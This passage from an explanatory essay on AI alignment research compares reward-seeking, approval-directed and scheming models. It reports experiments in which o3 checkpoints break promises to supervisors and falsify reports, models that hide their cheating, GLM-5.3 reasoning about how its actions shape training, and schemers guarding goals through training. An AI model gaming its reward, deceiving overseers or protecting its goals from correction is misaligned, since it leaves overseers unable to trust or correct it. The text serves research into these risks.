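One reader replied that Byrnes's argument applies to his own remedy. If the system that reads thoughts makes any mistakes, the agent can learn to produce the inner signs of sincerity without being sincere, and it again follows rules only when it can't get away with breaking them. Byrnes partly agreed, saying the argument applies to at least some rewards that depend on thoughts. The Google accident somewhat supports the objection, although written reasoning may be easier for a model to adjust than the activity that produces it.

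A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objects more broadly that a very capable system working hard to increase any single number will tend towards extreme ways of doing so, however clever the number's design. Byrnes recognises a version of this problem, in which an agent whose motives fit its reward too closely will exploit the reward's errors, for example by kidnapping people's families to force them to give good feedback. Developers could stop adjusting the agent's motives earlier, but those motives might then fit the reward badly in new situations.

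Another reader asked whose approval would count. People can see that birds have preferences but don't care whether a bird approves of their lunch, and a powerful AI might regard people similarly. Byrnes answered that this depends on design details that nobody has worked out yet.

Byrnes has strong concerns that approval reward wouldn't work in a very capable AI, and he says researchers don't yet know how to build it or exactly how it works in people. He also lists some of its less attractive effects in people, including seeking credit, avoiding blame and pursuing status. Each of these can give a person a reason to mislead whoever is judging her.

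## Which motivation does training on ratings produce?

Training a model on an overseer's ratings might produce an approval-directed agent or a reward seeker, even if no action could mislead the overseer. It might also produce a model that cares about neither approval nor scores but has learned many habits that happen to please her.

Turner argues that a model should come to want reward only if thoughts of reward helped produce its behaviour. This argument also applies to approval. If a model writes a good program by thinking about loops and error messages, a high rating strengthens those thoughts but doesn't create a wish to please an overseer the model never thought about. Anyone who dismisses reward seekers on these grounds should also doubt that training on ratings will produce approval-directed agents.

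Carlsmith still takes reward seeking seriously, because developers can train away many other goals more easily. They can put a curious model in situations where following its curiosity scores badly, whereas successfully pursuing reward never scores badly. But a wish for considered approval is just as hard to train away, as long as the ratings match what the overseer would think on reflection. In that case, Carlsmith's argument explains why training might remove curiosity, but not why it would favour a reward seeker over an approval-directed agent.

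### A goal extracted from the approvals

An agent could also try to predict approval and end up pursuing a goal of its own. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this possibility in response to an essay by Christiano on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety.

The essay groups approval-directed agents with agents that do what the user would tell them to and agents that learn the user's short-term preferences. Christiano argues that all three can tolerate large errors. He pictures the correct interpretation of what people want as the centre of a huge crater. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, so it will eventually reach the centre.

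According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that a system learning to predict a person may settle on a general rule, such as that the person approves of whatever maximises expected utility. The system would then have to decide what counts as utility and how to reason about what would happen, and its answers would differ from the person's. It might conclude that killing the users maximises expected utility, and so predict that the person would approve.

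Suppose Hugh, the overseer, has approved of thousands of actions at a hospital, and nearly all of them shortened the waiting list. The rule "Hugh approves of whatever shortens the list" fits these examples well. An agent that relied on this rule would expect Hugh to approve of closing the booking line, since the list would shrink if nobody could join it. The agent would be approval-directed in form, but in practice it would pursue short waiting lists.

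Christiano was unconvinced. He thought any person would find the prediction that Hugh would approve comically bad, so he saw the dispute as being about how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that this might seem easy to us because we are people predicting people, but he still thought it fairly easy to predict that someone won't endorse actions that kill him.

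Language models have since strengthened his side of the argument, because a good one can predict that Hugh would object to closing the booking line. But an accurate prediction only helps if the model acts on it. If training has made the model want short waiting lists, it may close the line even though it knows Hugh would object. So Yudkowsky's worry remains, as a claim about the model's motives.

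Another researcher, Ryan Carey, thought the answer depended on how the agent chooses. If it picks actions much as a person might, an action close to a good one will probably be good too. If it searches for the action with the highest predicted approval, it may find an extreme one that nobody anticipated. One compromise is to pick at random from, say, the best-rated 1 per cent of actions that a person might take. If a person would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, this agent would do it at most once in 10,000. Restricting the choice to a hundredth of the possibilities can make any one of them at most a hundred times more likely, whereas searching for the highest rating has no such limit.

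### How a motive survives training

Mallen's behavioural selection model is a way to work out which motives could survive training. A motive keeps its influence over a model only if training reinforces the behaviour it leads to. Mallen therefore traces a causal chain from the model's actions to reward, then to reinforcement, and then to influence over the model's behaviour after release. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, he sorts motives by which part of this chain they target.

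Fitness-seekers want influence after release for its own sake, or something shortly before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers want something that such influence would help them achieve. A kludge is a mixture of motives aimed at earlier steps in that chain, such as finishing the task, avoiding errors and sounding polite, which together happen to earn as much reward as possible. All of these can behave almost perfectly in training, so the training data doesn't determine which one a developer gets.

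The outcome then depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, the other properties that make training more likely to find and keep one motive than another. Simplicity may be one of them. Training reinforces a single, general goal in every situation, which favours both fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also has to remember that it seeks reward only as a means to another goal, and be ready to stop when reward no longer serves that goal. If the model never uses this extra reasoning in training, it may lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

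Mallen stresses that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. Developers can also make them less likely through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it is allowed to exploit flaws in the scoring. A model that just wants to follow instructions can then earn nearly as much reward as a reward seeker, so training is less likely to replace it.

Considered approval would fit just before the recorded rating on Mallen's chain, although it isn't one of the targets listed there. An approval-directed agent scores lower than a reward seeker only when considered approval and the recorded rating differ. Suppose that both agents earn 8 on 990 tasks out of 1,000. On the other 10, the reward seeker takes a shortcut that the overseer would reject on reflection and earns 10, while the approval-directed agent works honestly and earns 6. The reward seeker averages 8.02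 and the approval-directed agent 7.98. The gap is tiny, but it always favours the reward seeker. If the team fixes the scoring on those 10 tasks, the gap disappears, and the motivation that training produces depends on the priors. Better ratings therefore remove a pressure towards reward seeking without creating a pressure against it. MONA wouldn't change this, since it affects which rewards an action gets credit for.

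A motive also has to be present before training can strengthen it. *Fitness-Seekers* describes selection in words, while *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in a trait's frequency to the covariance between the trait and success, which here means reward. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to score above average.

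Suppose a model writes four answers to one question, which score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and it thinks about the grader only while writing the best two. Those two average 0.75 and the others 0.45, so the update makes thinking about the grader more common, even if that thinking did not improve the answers. The update would not have this effect if the model had thought about the grader in all four answers or in none.

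The paper tests this with a very simple model, a table giving the probability of each action. Reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The researchers gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation matched these changes very closely. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, even if it would have correlated strongly with reward.

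Reward seeking could therefore spread without anybody deliberately rewarding it, provided that the model sometimes thinks about its reward and its attempts tend to score better when it does. Likewise, ratings alone can't strengthen an approval-directed motive if the model never considers what its overseer would think after long reflection. A team that wants this motive would then have to introduce it some other way, for example by training the model on examples of such reasoning before rating its outputs.

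### What varied training favours

Developers now train models on many kinds of task, which may affect the motivation that results. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework describing the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

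Training on varied tasks could favor a general strategy of working out what the grader wants over habits that each work on only one kind of task. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10,000 updates. If they all go on one kind of task, a habit that works only there gets as much practice as the general strategy. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each habit gets about 100 updates, while the general strategy could still benefit from all 10,000. Thinking about the grader may also help a model discover new ways to score well, which would give the strategy a further advantage.

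An earlier mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. The model compares reasoning about reward with behaviour that earns reward without considering it. Even if reasoning about reward starts out very rare, enough variety in training can make it dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

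All this assumes that practice on one task carries over to others. If learning what a grader of computer programs wants doesn't help with medical questions, the general strategy loses much of its advantage.

Training on varied tasks also doesn't obviously favour reward over approval. "Do what the overseer would endorse after careful thought" is as general a motive as "do what will score well", and practice on every task could reinforce it in the same way. Varied training gives developers a reason to expect a general motive instead of separate habits for particular tasks. Which motive they get still depends on how often each one occurs at the start of training, and on how often the recorded scores disagree with what the overseer would endorse after careful thought.

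### Giving the grader and the user different tastes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test whether a real model is following its grader. The researchers changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too.

To change these beliefs, the researchers wrote thousands of fake documents, including blog posts, memos and academic papers, and trained the model to predict the text. One set describes OpenAI's automatic grader as giving higher scores to code that builds lists with a compact expression called a comprehension. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, not how AI models respond, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them. The researchers avoided putting the information in the prompt because a capable model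 might not believe it or might recognise a test.

A model may act on a belief about the grader without wanting the grade. If it learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may instead have inferred that users like comprehensions, since developers presumably reward what users like. Early versions of the experiment had this problem. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support European law, and wrote comprehensions.

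The researchers therefore put the preferences in conflict. One copy of a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader favours comprehensions, users favour loops) − R(grader favours loops, users favour comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs in which the copy uses comprehensions. Suppose a model uses them 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. It evidently likes comprehensions, but the gap is only 2 points, so the grader has little influence on it. A model that wants the grade shows a large positive gap, and a model that wants what users want shows a negative one.

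For many of their comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the program has the feature. With the raw rates, a model that already used comprehensions nearly all the time could hardly show any change. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts about the same as a rise from 90 to 96 per cent.

The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right target for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role less well than the others, and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

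Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of programming style, six pairings of the grader, users, leadership and European law, and both directions of every conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gap between the two sides stayed flat or changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The growth was clear on some tasks but weak or uncertain on others.

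The most striking result concerns honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
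|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often before it learned from any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped it from lying, even though that copy had also learned that the leadership wanted it to finish the job. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

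Training on cheating also widened the average gap in favour of the grader. The gap was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 points to 15.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easy-to-exploit and hard-to-exploit environments differently. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Thoughts about the grader had therefore helped it earn reward, which is Turner's condition for training to strengthen them.

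A course project that tried the method on Olmo 3 didn't find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The result is a reason not to assume that all such training makes models seek reward, though one small project doesn't overturn the results for o3.

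The method can also miss a reward seeker. Some models recognised the conflict as a test, and one chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. The o3 results show what one kind of training can do, but they come from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

### The recorded rating and considered approval

These experiments distinguish wanting a good grade from wanting what users or developers want. None of them distinguishes wanting the recorded rating from wanting considered approval, and apparently no other experiment has done so yet. In the documents about o3, the grader's preference and the score it enters always agree. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking to include both models that value a grader's or overseer's approval as an end in itself and models that seek approval to gain influence later.

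An approval-directed agent could therefore get almost any result on the test, depending on its overseer. If it treated the grader as its overseer, it would follow the grader and look like a reward seeker, although it might have no interest in altering a score. It would look like the opposite if its overseer were OpenAI's leadership, because it would follow the leadership instead.

Researchers could adapt the method to find out. They might teach one copy of a model that a known fault in the scoring system gives full marks to code with single quotation marks, although the people in charge of grading would prefer double ones when they looked carefully. Another copy would learn the reverse. A model that wanted the recorded rating would use the quotation marks that the fault rewards, and an approval-directed agent would use the ones the people prefer. But a model that used the preferred marks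 might not be approval-directed, because it might just want to write code that people like. To distinguish these two motivations, the researchers would need a case like the misleading summary, where even a careful overseer approves of something that doesn't serve her.

### Reward beyond the current episode

The o3 experiments also don't show how far ahead a model's interest in reward extends. A reward-on-the-episode seeker has no reason to care how its present action will change later versions of itself. In October 2026, researchers at Apollo found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes considers this (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In transcripts of ordinary tests, the model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its output, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely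 later. It then took this into account in deciding what to do.

GLM-5.3 reasoned this way unprompted, in tasks that didn't mention training or future models. It seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that training didn't change those goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests during reinforcement learning. If so, an interest in the present score can develop into an interest in how training changes the model, which is closer to scheming. The transcripts show that a model can reason this way, but not that it can successfully protect a goal.

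A 2026 forecast for models in the near future gives probabilities for how far a reward seeker's interest will extend:

| Kind of reward seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wants reward only on the current episode | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode, and behaves in training so as to keep that goal | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode, but doesn't protect that goal | 20% |

The main argument for the 55 per cent is that caring about other episodes can lower a model's reward when episodes affect one another. For example, if developers reward honest confessions separately, a model that also wants reward in future episodes may still hide its cheating so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited. Its confession then scores badly, and training pushes the model away from such behaviour. Something similar could happen when several copies work on one codebase and one neglects its own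 part to help the others.

A model could avoid this pressure by hiding its wider goal during training, but the forecaster doubts that models in the near future will be very good at it. Hiding may be especially hard for a model that wants reward, because it constantly has chances to get more during training. A model that wanted paperclips would know that it couldn't make any in training, and could wait. The change from wanting reward in all episodes to wanting it in one may also be small, since the model would still want reward and only its idea of whose reward counts would have to change. That idea seems easy to change. Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, as though it identified with that one conversation.

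Training could also produce goals that extend beyond the current episode. Most writing about AI refers to a system by a single name, so a model may begin reinforcement learning thinking of all its copies as one self. If its training episodes don't affect one another, which is still common, training may not correct a desire for reward across all episodes. The forecast therefore gives 20 per cent to models that have this desire but don't protect it. A model that does protect it is more likely to pass developers' inspections, because it cares about reaching release and tries to avoid detection. Even a model that cares only about the current episode when training ends might develop wider goals later, for instance through notes that copies leave for each other.

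The three figures add up to 100 per cent because they are conditional on the model seeking reward. If the chance of that were, for example, 30 per cent, the chance of a reward-on-the-episode seeker would be 0.3 × 0.55, or 16.5 per cent. The other 70 per cent would cover kludges, schemers with other goals, models that want what their developers want, and approval-directed agents. The forecast includes no figure for any of these.
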